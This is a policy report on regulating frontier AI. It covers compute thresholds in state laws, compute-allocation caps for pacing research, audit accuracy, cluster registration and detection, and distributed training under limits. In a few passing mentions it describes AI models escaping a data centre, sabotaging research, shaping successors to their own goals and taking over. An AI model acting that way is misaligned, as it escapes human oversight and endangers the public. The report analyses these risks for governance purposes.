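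Ball and Ramakrishnan thought a hybrid of this kind, in which one large model brings the whole company under the law, could be a sensible intermediate step. The state laws only partly regulate the company as a whole, because many of their duties still concern frontier models. The weaker model with knowledge of biological weapons would fall outside the developer's framework if its training took less than 10²⁶ operations. The framework must also explain how the developer protects unreleased weights, but the laws do not mention secret training methods, which were the paper's first example. The quarterly summaries of internal use come closest to what the paper proposed. None of the three laws limits how much compute a developer uses or how the developer divides it between research and customers.

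The affiliate rule also leaves a gap, because it counts affiliates' revenue but not their compute. Suppose one subsidiary trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and passes it to a sister company, which trains it with another 3 × 10²⁵. The model's total is 1.1 × 10²⁶, but California defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on the model. On a literal reading, neither subsidiary qualifies. New York and Illinois define "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, which should cover this arrangement.

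Ball and Ramakrishnan expected such attempts and were not very worried. Courts and regulators in other fields already look past artificial company structures, for example with the common-control tests of banking law. The manoeuvre would also be obvious because so few companies work at the frontier. That seems right for a well-known developer splitting up its budget, but it is less reassuring about a company that regulators have never heard of.

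Here too, it is hard for regulators to tell which companies are covered. A state can check revenue against audited accounts or tax returns, but none of the laws expressly requires a developer to report how much compute it used. A company that decides it is below the threshold has nothing to file. California at least requires its Department of Technology to review the law's definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders could verify that a company is covered, and whether the company could tell before it starts training. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to pass.

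### The parallel with bank supervision

Bank supervisors examine a bank's capital, controls and management rather than approving each loan, and they keep doing so because a bank's condition can change quickly. Ball and Ramakrishnan use this example to explain why AI developers need continuing attention. A failure in a bank's procedures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug normally stays as safe as it was when it left the factory. A widely used AI model is closer to the bank's product, because its safety depends on how the developer maintains it and responds to new attacks.

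Supervisors look at a banking group as a whole, because losses in one subsidiary can bring down the others. If the group operates in several countries, the home supervisor, usually in the parent company's country, oversees the entire group. Host supervisors oversee the subsidiaries in their own countries, and the two exchange information.

The Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which regulators closed in 1991 after a huge fraud, is the standard example of what can go wrong when an international bank has no home supervisor. Its holding company was in Luxembourg, its main banking subsidiaries were in Luxembourg and the Cayman Islands, and it ran much of its business from London. No supervisor oversaw the whole group. In 1992 the Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors agree on international standards, recommended that every international bank have a home authority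 able to supervise its whole group.

An AI developer's home state could likewise examine its training, security and internal use, while host states dealt with services and incidents on their own territory. The three state laws do not divide the work this way. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in California, but New York and Illinois will also want the summaries of internal risk that California receives, and a single incident will require a report to each state. California and New York can accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting. Illinois can accept a federal rule in place of its whole Act if that rule also requires independent audits. None of the three states has a similar arrangement for another state's regulator or a foreign one.

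New York comes closest to the banking model. It is setting up its AI office inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. The office can write further reporting rules, and from January large frontier developers will need a current disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. This is still registration rather than licensing, because the Act lists no grounds for the office to refuse a statement.

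The parallel with banking has limits. AI has no agreed measure of safety like the capital ratio, which compares a bank's own funds with its risky assets. A host country can also make a foreign bank's subsidiary keep capital locally, which gives depositors some protection if the parent fails. Illinois cannot protect its residents in that way from a model that escapes from a data centre in Texas. Host states therefore depend more on the home state's supervision in AI than in banking, and they would need a better reason to trust it than a published framework.

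### Small firms, foreign firms, joint ventures and landlords

None of the three laws would cover a company with 40 employees that used 10²⁴ FLOP to train a biology model, even if the model could help someone design a pathogen. Regulators could not bring the company under the laws by designation either, whereas the European Commission can designate a general-purpose model below its threshold. California's legislature stated in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

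Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that regulating large developers may not be enough if dangerous capabilities spread widely, but argue that it would still be necessary, because the most advanced systems will bring new risks first and somebody has to study them. They have no very good answer for companies behind the frontier. A second rule on firms might work while there were only a few such companies. After that, the options would include strict limits on possessing powerful models, which would threaten personal liberty, and heavy investment in protecting critical infrastructure. A firm-level law therefore needs to be paired with another measure for narrow but dangerous models.

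New York's law can cover foreign developers, because it applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state. If ByteDance trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations on the Malaysian cluster and offered it to New Yorkers, it would have to register and publish a framework. The revenue test has no geographical limit, so ByteDance's sales in China would count towards it.

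The clause could also apply to a developer that did no business in New York but published its model's weights, if someone in the state ran the model. Collecting a fine would be harder, because the Act, unlike EU law, doesn't require a foreign developer to appoint a local representative, and a penalty of $1 million may not persuade a company without American assets to cooperate. The Act doesn't cover a foreign model that nobody develops, offers or runs in New York.

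Joint ventures are hard to classify because affiliation depends on control, which none of the three laws defines. Two technology companies might each own half of a new venture that trains a frontier model and has no revenue. In New York and Illinois the definition of a "person" expressly includes a joint venture, so the venture would be a frontier developer. It would be a large frontier developer only if at least one parent counted as an affiliate. If neither parent controlled the venture alone, both could argue that their revenues don't count.

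The registers would not help, because only large developers have to name their owners. American banking law deals with similar cases by treating ownership of 25% of a bank's voting shares as control, and a state could adopt a similar threshold. Alternatively, a regulator could argue that the parents and the venture are a group acting in concert.

A compute provider that trains no models has no duties under these laws, however large it is. Oracle owns the Abilene site, but the duties for models trained there fall on OpenAI. A company that runs other developers' models for millions of customers without training its own also has no duties. Google and Amazon have duties only if they, or a company in the same group, have trained a frontier model.

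Developers decide what to train, how to test it and whom to give it to, so the safety duties for those decisions belong with them. But a developer that rents computing power can only promise as much security as its provider supplies, and a state that receives reports only from developers will not learn about customers who have failed to identify themselves as developers. Lowering the revenue threshold would not fix this. Even a test based on compute spending would need careful wording to avoid covering companies that buy chips only to rent them out.

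### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Washington has mostly relied on voluntary measures. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which the federal government can examine the national-security risks of the most advanced systems for up to a month before release. Developers choose whether to take part, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). The examination concerns a particular model, but it depends on an arrangement with the firm. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework for these reviews, which was still confidential, in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). (ARI is Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group.)

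ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, from August 2026, is the most detailed plan for a binding federal law on firms. The law would cover a developer that has trained or begun to train a model with at least 10²⁶ FLOP and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. On the assumptions above, one training run of that size costs at least $100 million with 16-bit numbers, but only about $70 million with 8-bit numbers. The law might therefore not cover a developer that trained one 8-bit model of that size and little else.

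ARI mainly objects that the state laws let developers write their own safety frameworks. A state can punish a company for ignoring its framework, but the law does not guarantee that the framework was any good. This is a serious weakness, and it may encourage developers to write vague frameworks, since it is easier to catch a developer breaking precise promises. Illinois's auditors will check whether developers comply with the law, including by following their own frameworks, but this only partly solves the problem.

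Under the plan, a federal regulator would set minimum standards and raise them over time. One team of officials would test models and another would examine the company's safety practices, much as the Federal Reserve continuously supervises the largest banks. Private verifiers could do some of the work later, but the government would always judge whether a framework was adequate.

Developers would also have to report every quarter on how far they had automated their own AI research, and report any material change within four business days. The government could halt dangerous development, internal use or release, but its order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. Compliance with the federal rules would satisfy state requirements that were no stricter. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

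Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published their own proposals for federal legislation. In Congress, Representative Jay Obernolte's discussion draft, *The Great American AI Act*, also defines affiliates by control, but its wording is narrower than the states' because it mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, that would leave out a subsidiary that the parent owns directly, though a drafter could easily correct this.

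The White House chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed an accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee for each company, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). These commitments apply to the company as a whole, much like the middle range of duties in the 2025 paper, and they cover Nvidia whether or not it has trained a frontier model. But the accord is not legally enforceable and does not cover developers that have not signed it. The government cannot use it to penalise a signatory that dismisses its auditor, whereas from 2028 Illinois will be able to fine a large frontier developer that goes without one.

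## The firm's compute budget: proposals to cap research use

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois let a developer divide its compute between research and customers as it likes. Several proposals from the second half of 2026 would limit the share it can use to make its models more capable.

Around the end of July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors. About a week later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) responded with *How to pace the US frontier*, which described four options that the United States could adopt on its own. They write for the AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes forecasts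 and policy scenarios for advanced AI. They use "pacing" to mean delaying when developers build AI above a given level of capability.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their compute and have an independent auditor check the figures. The companies would then move compute from capabilities research to safety research and to serving customers.

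### From GPU-hours to published shares

A company would start by logging every job it runs on AI chips. The log would measure jobs in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour. It would cover all the compute the company uses, so the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic rent would count towards their budgets.

The entry for a research job lists the job's owner, chip type, time, code and datasets, and links to any further jobs or AI agents the job starts. An inference entry lists the model, the number of tokens it processed, the account that sent the request and whether the company will train on the result. It also includes the transcript, unless the customer's contract forbids the company to keep one. Software that monitors for misuse has its own entries, which link to the workloads it monitors.

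The company then converts the hours of different chips into a common unit. Suppose a developer uses 270,000 H100s and 100,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips. At 2.3 H100-equivalents each, the TPUs count as 230,000 H100s, for a total of 500,000. Over two weeks, or 336 hours, that is 168 million H100-hours. The company has to publish its conversion ratios because it may use one type of chip mostly for research and another mostly for customers, in which case a different ratio would change the research and customer shares.

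Next, people and AI classifiers sort the workloads by whether they contribute to capabilities. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, including spare chips, chips under repair and new racks not yet in use.

The company publishes the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, along with its method, the likely errors and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research, and projects that use more compute are more likely to be chosen. If each of the 30 draws is independent, a project with 10% of the compute in this group has a 96% chance of appearing at least once, and a project with 1% has a 26% chance.

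In the last step, a third-party auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen would first make the disclosure part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, so that a false report has legal consequences. The law's maximum fine of $1 million would hardly deter the hypothetical developer, whose chips would cost that much to rent every hour at $2 per H100-hour. They want to move the reports as soon as possible to a channel with real liability, such as a company's financial statements.

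### What a 20% share would mean

In a blog post with the same title as their proposal, Larsen and Dean (2026) give an example of a company's compute budget before and after reallocation. The next table applies their percentages to the invented developer. It has a separate row for customer inference that the company later trains on, because the percentages add up to 100 only if this is counted separately from the company's other work for customers.

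| Use of compute | Before | After | Before (million H100-hours) | After (million H100-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | 31.9 | 85.7 |
| Customer inference used for training | 2% | 1% | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% | 6.7 | 18.5 |
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% | 107.5 | 31.9 |
| Other research | 4% | 11% | 6.7 | 18.5 |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | 11.8 | 11.8 |

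The second and fourth rows both count as capabilities compute, so the capabilities share falls from 66% to 20%. For the invented developer, capabilities compute falls from 110.9 million to 33.6 million H100-hours every two weeks, or from 330,000 H100-equivalents working full time to 100,000. On the earlier assumptions, the developer could still train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP in 29 days instead of nine, but only if it stopped all its other capabilities research meanwhile.

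The reallocation frees 46% of the budget. Most of this goes to customers, so the developer would have to sell them about two and a half times as much compute as before. It might have to cut prices to attract that much demand.

Actual budgets differ from the illustration and from each other. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI split its compute evenly between inference and research in 2025. Dagens PS's *AI-jätten satsar 9 100 miljarder*, citing the Financial Times, reports that about 25% of Anthropic's compute serves paying customers and the rest goes to research and training. These categories don't exactly match those in the table, but the same cap would probably force a larger cut at Anthropic than at OpenAI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave a snapshot of its compute allocation in September 2026, and the company plans to have embedded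 outside evaluators monitor such figures.

Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI systems improve themselves, by a year. They expect that a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable policy in place. This cap is stricter than the 20% in the illustration, and it would have to start within weeks of the post's publication. The estimate also depends on how much compute AI progress needs, and the delay would be shorter if researchers can find important improvements with small experiments. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they are not very confident in any one detail.

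The cap applies to all research because a rule that only delayed large training runs would let researchers keep improving their algorithms. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the resulting stock of unused discoveries a "software overhang". Capabilities could jump when the government approved a run, and China could steal the developer's discoveries in the meantime. The EU's count of training compute excludes most of this algorithmic research.

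### Where capabilities research ends

Dean and Larsen count compute as capabilities compute if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. Their main examples are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating and filtering data, training more capable models, and running any internal inference that supports this work.

Internal inference is hard to classify because the same model on the same chips can do both capabilities research and safety work. For example, a coding agent might rewrite the company's training software to run faster, then test whether a new model would help someone build a weapon. The two tasks could use the same amount of computation and the same number of tokens. Classifying them therefore requires information about their purpose, which the log helps provide by linking internal inference to the research jobs it launched.

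Reinforcement learning complicates this further, because each attempt the model makes at a task is technically inference but usually serves to produce a more capable model. A rule that exempted all inference would exempt much of modern training. Even work for customers can count as capabilities work, as when a company trains on its customers' conversations or on paraphrases of them.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, set three requirements for a definition. Restricting the activities it covers should slow AI progress substantially, and should do so even after companies adjust or relabel their work to avoid the restriction. Experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity. Westover and Sheffield point out that the simplest definition, which counts everything an AI company does, meets all three.

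They propose a narrower definition because it lets companies use the rest of their compute for safety and keeps models available to the public, which spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do. In doubtful cases they would count an activity as capabilities research, because wrongly restricting harmless work does less damage than wrongly exempting work that speeds up AI progress. Activities that need little compute can go in either category. If the definition proved too hard to apply, they would drop the exemption for narrow safety work, the one for narrow product development, or both.

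A broad definition could, however, discourage safety work. Suppose a team finds a way to make models follow instructions more reliably. The method makes them both safer and more useful, so the team's compute counts towards the 20%, and its project competes for compute with attempts to build a stronger model. A company under commercial pressure might cut the safety project first. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) addresses a similar tension in counting the compute behind a model, and looks for standards that are hard to game but do not discourage responsible risk management.

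Dean and Larsen also leave some room for disagreement. The cap covers compute with "any" positive effect on capabilities, but they describe exempt research as having "minimal" effects, so a project with a small effect could fit either description. They admit that a crisp definition is difficult, and think the exact boundary matters little provided that a company cannot achieve large capability gains with the compute it reports as exempt. This seems right for voluntary disclosure, but a company facing a penalty would want a clearer rule.

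### How accurate an audit could be

An auditor has to confirm that the company used its recorded compute as it claims and that the record is complete. Lifland argues that nearly every proposal for pacing requires both checks, apart from extreme ones such as switching off the chips. If the government had to approve each large training run, for example, it would need to know that no data centre was running an unapproved one. Even under a rule that only required safeguards, the government would need some assurance that the company had not disabled them on part of its hardware.

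Dean and Larsen consider their baseline method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a binding limit would give companies a strong incentive to get around it. They estimate that additional auditing measures could keep the error at about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. This estimate assumes that companies and auditors carry out those measures. The system is a proposal, so a trial inside a real company could produce a different figure.

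If the 6% refers to total compute, the hypothetical developer could be using about 10 million more H100-hours for capabilities research every two weeks than it reports. That would take 30,000 H100-equivalents running continuously, which could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about 96 days. A reported share of 20% might be 26%. The audit could still clearly distinguish a company at 66% from one at 20%, but it could not settle whether a company was at 19% or 22%. A regulator would therefore have to set the limit below the level it wanted, or penalise only large violations.

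### The four options of August 2026

In an earlier post, Lifland and colleagues list several possible domestic rules, including limits on compute shares. Their figures are examples.

| Option | Example | What someone must check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause on improving capabilities | 100% of compute for customer inference | That the company does nothing else with its chips |
| Minimum shares of compute | 70% for customer inference, 25% for transparent safety work | The shares, and the publication of the safety work |
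| Limit on models used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months ago | Which models do research inside the company |
| Maximum level of risk | Less than 1% existential risk a month | The company's models, plans and safeguards |

They would start with the pause, because it is the simplest to carry out, and work towards the risk limit, which they consider the best rule if the government can execute it well. In between, they would choose either the minimum shares or the nine-month delay, but not both. They think the government could impose pacing with almost no preparation, although preparation would make it cheaper and more effective.

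The minimum shares are stricter than the November illustration because they leave only 5% of the budget for everything else. For the invented developer, that is 8.4 million H100-hours every two weeks instead of 33.6 million. They also avoid much of the argument over definitions. For the 25% share, the auditor only has to check whether the company has published its code and outputs, with limited exceptions, rather than decide whether each project is really about safety. A company could do capabilities research there, but its competitors would see the results. Some safety research may be dangerous to publish, though, and the exceptions would have to deal with that.

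The government would also measure the capabilities of the companies' best models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the minimum shares if progress was faster or slower than it wanted. The post suggests using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, ideally with some private tests that companies cannot prepare for.

Unlike a cap, the nine-month delay places no limit on research compute, so human researchers and older models could use the whole budget. It is meant to slow the feedback loop in which each new model immediately helps build the next one, and to postpone when a model becomes capable enough to sabotage research or shape its successor to suit its own goals.

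A limit on risk would reward safer methods directly. A company could lower its assessed risk by choosing a safer algorithm that needed ten times as much compute, whereas a cap on research compute would make that algorithm harder to use. However, assessors would have to quantify existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, and there is no agreed way to do so. The example figure is also high, because a company that ran a 1% risk every month would accumulate a risk of about 11% over a year. Lifland and colleagues concede that such subjective judgements leave more room for government malice or incompetence.

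The group considers the same options promising for an international agreement, with some changes, and wants domestic pacing to give way to an international system as early as feasible. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the group had published shortly before, countries coordinate before serious domestic regulation begins. The August post puts domestic regulation first. The biggest practical difference between the domestic and international versions is probably verification, since an American regulator can send auditors into a company in San Francisco but not into one in Beijing.

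Other supporters of pacing would wait for clearer evidence of danger. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, proposes that the government first specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and at what threshold. A company that crossed the threshold would then face incentives to shift compute and staff towards inference, new applications or safer research. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, add that they are not certain the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides. Dean and Larsen, by contrast, would have companies start in January. The two positions are closer on disclosure, because a government that waited for companies to cross a threshold would still need to know how they were using their compute.

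### Secrets, competitors and growing budgets

A complete log of a developer's workloads would reveal its experiments, datasets and best ideas, and much about its customers. The public would see only percentages and short project descriptions, but the auditor would need to see more. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a way to reduce this exposure. Network devices record evidence of what the chips did, and the developer keeps that evidence. The verifier receives only signed hashes, which are short codes that do not reveal a record but stop matching it if someone changes it. The verifier can later pick records at random, and the developer must enter them into a secure computing environment that releases only an answer in an agreed format. Both sides have to trust that environment, which may be difficult for rival governments, but within one country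 an auditor working under a confidentiality agreement might be enough.

Competition from China is a harder problem. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind the leading American ones, and that the gap would be 13 to 14 months if they could not follow the American lead. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, copy techniques that have already worked and benefit from stolen secrets. Lifland and colleagues also argue that slower American progress would leave China with less to copy. ChinaTalk adds that each further step in capability needs several times as much compute as the last, so an American company that gave up a large part of its research compute would lose less ground than one might expect. It concludes that the United States would lose a chunk of its lead under limits on inputs,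 but probably not all of it.

The conclusion depends on Chinese developers slowing down as well. Larsen and Dean estimate a delay of one year, which is longer than the present lead of six or seven months, so China would take the lead if it kept up its current pace. If it lost everything it gains from following, a 13-month gap would be just enough. The true effect is probably in between, and neither estimate is precise enough to show who would be ahead.

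Competition within the United States matters too. Fist and colleagues say that a policy should not put more cautious developers at a disadvantage, but a voluntary cap that only one company adopted would do that. Dean and Larsen hope that verified disclosures would start a "race to the top", since a company could prove to its rivals that it had slowed down. But if several companies agreed to slow down together, they might break antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement among competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions give only partial protection. A company that discloses its own figures without an agreement should run less risk, and a legal requirement would largely remove the antitrust risk.

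Another objection is that a percentage cap does not limit growth in total compute. If the hypothetical developer cut capabilities research from 66% to 20% of its budget and then expanded its total compute 3.3 times, it would have as much research compute as before the cut. If its total doubled every year, that would take about 21 months. Epoch AI noted in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding their compute faster than the world as a whole. Larsen and Dean intend the cap to gain about a year, so this does not defeat their plan, but a fixed percentage would become less effective the longer it lasted.

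An absolute limit could also slow AI progress. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* recommends a hard cap on the total compute a company can use for internal research, and rejects taxes on tokens, moratoriums on data centres and six-month pauses in training as unattractive on their own. A hard cap of 100,000 H100-equivalents would initially equal the invented developer's 20% share, but would not rise when the company bought more chips. It would also set the same limit for companies of all sizes, whereas a percentage lets the company with the most compute do the most research.

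A percentage cap also depends on whose compute counts toward the total. For example, a 20% share of Google DeepMind's 1.58 million H100-equivalents would allow it about 316,000 for capabilities research. If the rule also counted an equal amount of compute that Google used for search and advertising, the allowance would double without any change in the research. A hard cap avoids this problem, but the regulator would still need to know which of Google's chips were used for AI research.

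## The data centre: registering large clusters

In October 2023, President Biden's executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to collect reports on the training of powerful models and on large computing clusters. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough cluster would have to tell the government where it was and how much computing power it had. The rule applied whatever the cluster was used for, so a company could have to report one without ever training a model.

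### The American reporting rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that also runs export controls, began with a mandatory survey of likely developers in January 2024. That September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). A company would have had to notify BIS if it did either of the following, or planned to within six months:

- carry out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations
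- acquire, develop or come into possession of a cluster with a theoretical maximum speed above 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, and with networking faster than 300 Gbit/s (billion bits per second) between its machines

Under the proposal, notifications would be due every quarter. BIS would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. The questions would cover training plans, security, who holds the model's weights, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. After its first notification, a company with nothing new to report would have to confirm this each quarter, and could stop after seven such quarters in a row. BIS would keep the answers confidential.

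The listed topics are all about models, though BIS could have added others. The order itself required reports of each cluster's location and computing power, but the proposal doesn't mention its tenants. Under such a rule, Oracle would have had to report its Abilene site, but not necessarily that OpenAI was using it.

The burden would have been small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and that all of them together would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports. With 15 companies, each would need about eight weeks of one employee's time a year. The rule set no safety standard and gave BIS no power to refuse a training run or a cluster. Its legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence.

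The rule covered only American citizens and permanent residents, individuals in the United States, and companies organised under American law, including their foreign branches. A foreign subsidiary is a separate company, so a cluster that an American firm held through a Malaysian subsidiary might not have had to be reported, unless BIS decided that the parent had acquired the cluster. Aolani, the operator of ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia, would not have had to report anything.

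The rule was still a proposal in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order it was meant to carry out. California, New York and Illinois later used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training runs, but none adopted the threshold for clusters.

### The cluster trigger in H100s

The proposal did not say which length of number to use when measuring a cluster's speed, and the answer changes the threshold by a factor of two:

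- 16-bit numbers: 10²⁰ ÷ 10¹⁵ = 100,000 H100s
- 8-bit numbers: 10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) = about 50,500 H100s

Since the rule refers to a theoretical maximum, the lower figure is probably the better reading for chips that can train with 8-bit numbers.

The two triggers complement each other. The smallest reportable cluster could complete a reportable training run in about a month (29 days in the earlier example). If a developer failed to report its run, BIS would at least know which clusters were large enough to have carried it out.

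BIS planned to update the thresholds, and it would have needed to by now. Colossus 2 had almost 15 times the computing speed of 100,000 H100s by late November 2026. Even Huawei's much smaller site at Horinger would be close to the threshold if an American company owned it.

The networking test determines which machines belong to the same cluster. The proposal counts machines that are "transitively connected", so if machine A has a fast link to B and B has one to C, all three are in the same cluster, even if they are in different buildings. A site with 200,000 H100s would have no reportable cluster if the chips were split into five separate networks of 40,000, because each network would be below the threshold on either reading.

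This makes a cluster rule much better suited to training than to inference. Training a large model usually requires fast links between all the chips, but a small group of chips can answer each customer request, so an operator can spread inference over as many networks as it likes. A rule that counted every AI chip at a site would cover both uses.

### Rules written for electricity and smuggling

The EU already requires data centres to report, but for energy policy. According to *The fallacy of sustainable Generative AI* (Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2026), operators of data centres with a power demand of 500 kW or more must send energy and water figures to a European database. An H100 needs roughly 1 kW once its server is included, so 500 kW can power about 500 of them. The EU's threshold is therefore 100 to 200 times lower than the American one.

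The main figures in the database are ratios. Power usage effectiveness, for example, divides a site's total electricity use by the electricity used by its computing equipment. A site with a score of 1.2 uses 0.2 kWh for cooling and other overheads for every kWh of computing. An operator that tripled its servers and cooled them equally well would report the same score. Onitiu and colleagues object to these ratios on environmental grounds, because operators can keep expanding while their scores stay level or improve. A regulator interested in AI would also be unable to see that growth from the scores. Onitiu and colleagues add that outsiders cannot tell how much of a site's processing is AI, and that operators are often unable or unwilling to disclose it.

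Still, the database could be a useful starting point, since it should list the operators of thousands of chips that no satellite would find. An AI regulator would only have to add a question about how many AI chips each site holds.

Malaysia plans to require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common AI chips) they import. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced the plan on 12 November 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026), the government also wants to know where each data centre is and which operators and large cloud companies are behind it. Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, of which 55 were running.

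Malaysia's plan to monitor chip use in data centres is meant to stop smuggling. In *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026), Johari explained that chips under US restrictions had to be used in Malaysia and not re-exported. He later narrowed the plan accordingly, so that operators would only have to disclose GPUs subject to US export controls, according to The Jakarta Post's *Not all Malaysian data centers face new US chip curb, Minister says* (2026). A data centre with only Huawei chips would presumably have nothing to declare, however large it was. The government expects to bring a data-centre bill to Parliament in 2027.

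Electricity data can expose a crude lie, such as when an operator imports 50,000 chips and then draws almost no power, but it cannot confirm a chip count. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out that an H100 is rated at 700 watts and Nvidia's newer B200 at 1,000, and that neither always draws its rated power. It also notes that processors, storage, networking and cooling add unknown amounts. Months can also pass between import and installation. The minister had not said whether operators would have to report serial numbers or accept inspections, and without either, the government would find it hard to check the declarations.

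If a regulator estimated New Carlisle's computing speed from its power draw, using Abilene's ratio of speed to power, the estimate would be more than 50% too high, according to Epoch AI's figures.

| | US proposal of 2024 | EU energy reporting | Malaysia's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Cluster above 10²⁰ operations per second, or training run above 10²⁶ | Site of 500 kW or more | None announced |
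| Who reports | American persons and companies | Data-centre operators | Data-centre operators |
| Main content | Clusters, training plans, security, test results | Energy and water figures | Electricity use, controlled GPUs, operators, locations |
| Status | Lapsed with the order | In force | Bill expected in 2027 |

### What satellites and sales records can find

A register is more useful if the state can detect clusters that are missing from it. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how small a facility can be before the usual detection methods fail, and finds that satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size might cover only 2,000 square metres, and few buildings so small have an array of cooling towers.

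Data centres are much harder to detect below 10 MW. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container. The 10 MW figure comes from a single open study, in which an image classifier found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below it. Intelligence agencies may well be able to detect smaller sites.

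The American cluster trigger was well above the roughly 10 MW at which satellites can find a site. A cluster of 50,000 to 100,000 H100s needs about 50 to 100 MW. A government could not use satellites to check the EU's 500 kW threshold, let alone the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in one proposed treaty. The limit of detection also depends on heat, not computing speed. As chips become more efficient, a 10 MW building will hold more compute.

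Koopmanschap and Barten caution that these results assume no operator is trying to hide a data centre. If one were, they could not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although they think sites near the upper end of that range would be difficult to conceal.

The owners of AI chips are easier to identify than the data centres that house them. Epoch AI had reportedly traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, or 78%, to the companies that owned them, but had located the facilities holding only 15%. The share located could be higher, because Epoch AI was looking only for large sites. It more recently estimates that its database covers 46% of operating compute, which is still well below 78%.

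Chip purchases are easier to trace than the buildings that house the chips. A few companies buy most of the chips, and their purchases appear in sales records and company accounts. But these companies spread the chips over many buildings, some owned by other firms, and researchers have to find the buildings one at a time.

A regulator would do better to begin with firms, because starting with buildings would mean searching for most of the compute before regulating any of it. It could require each large owner to list its sites and the chips in them, then compare the list with satellite images, electricity records and the chip makers' sales. The regulator would still need the addresses eventually, so that inspectors could visit the sites.

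Epoch AI had not traced 4.5 million chips to a particular company. It attributed 1.12 million of them to China and the rest to smaller firms and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these chips, leaving about a million untraced. Most of those probably belong to ordinary owners, but a million H100s would be enough for ten clusters at the higher reading of the American threshold.

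### Training across many small sites

These detection methods all work best on hardware in one place. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (May 2026), Rahman asked whether a developer could train a frontier-scale model on many scattered clusters, each too small to register. Newer training methods reduce the need for fast links, because each group of chips works alone for longer and sends much less data.

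Rahman works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose researchers drafted the treaty with the 16-H100 limit. The study tests that limit with a simulation based on published experiments. The simulated developer kept every cluster below the limit, used ordinary internet connections and had up to two years. It could still exceed every training threshold in the laws and proposals that Rahman considered, including the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP and California's 10²⁶.

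At 10²⁵ FLOP, the hardware for distributed training cost about three times as much as a single cluster would have. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it cost several billion dollars, and the model was only about as good as one trained efficiently in a single cluster with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This makes it hard to accept Rahman's conclusion that distributed training could match current frontier models, since the paper cites an estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-5.

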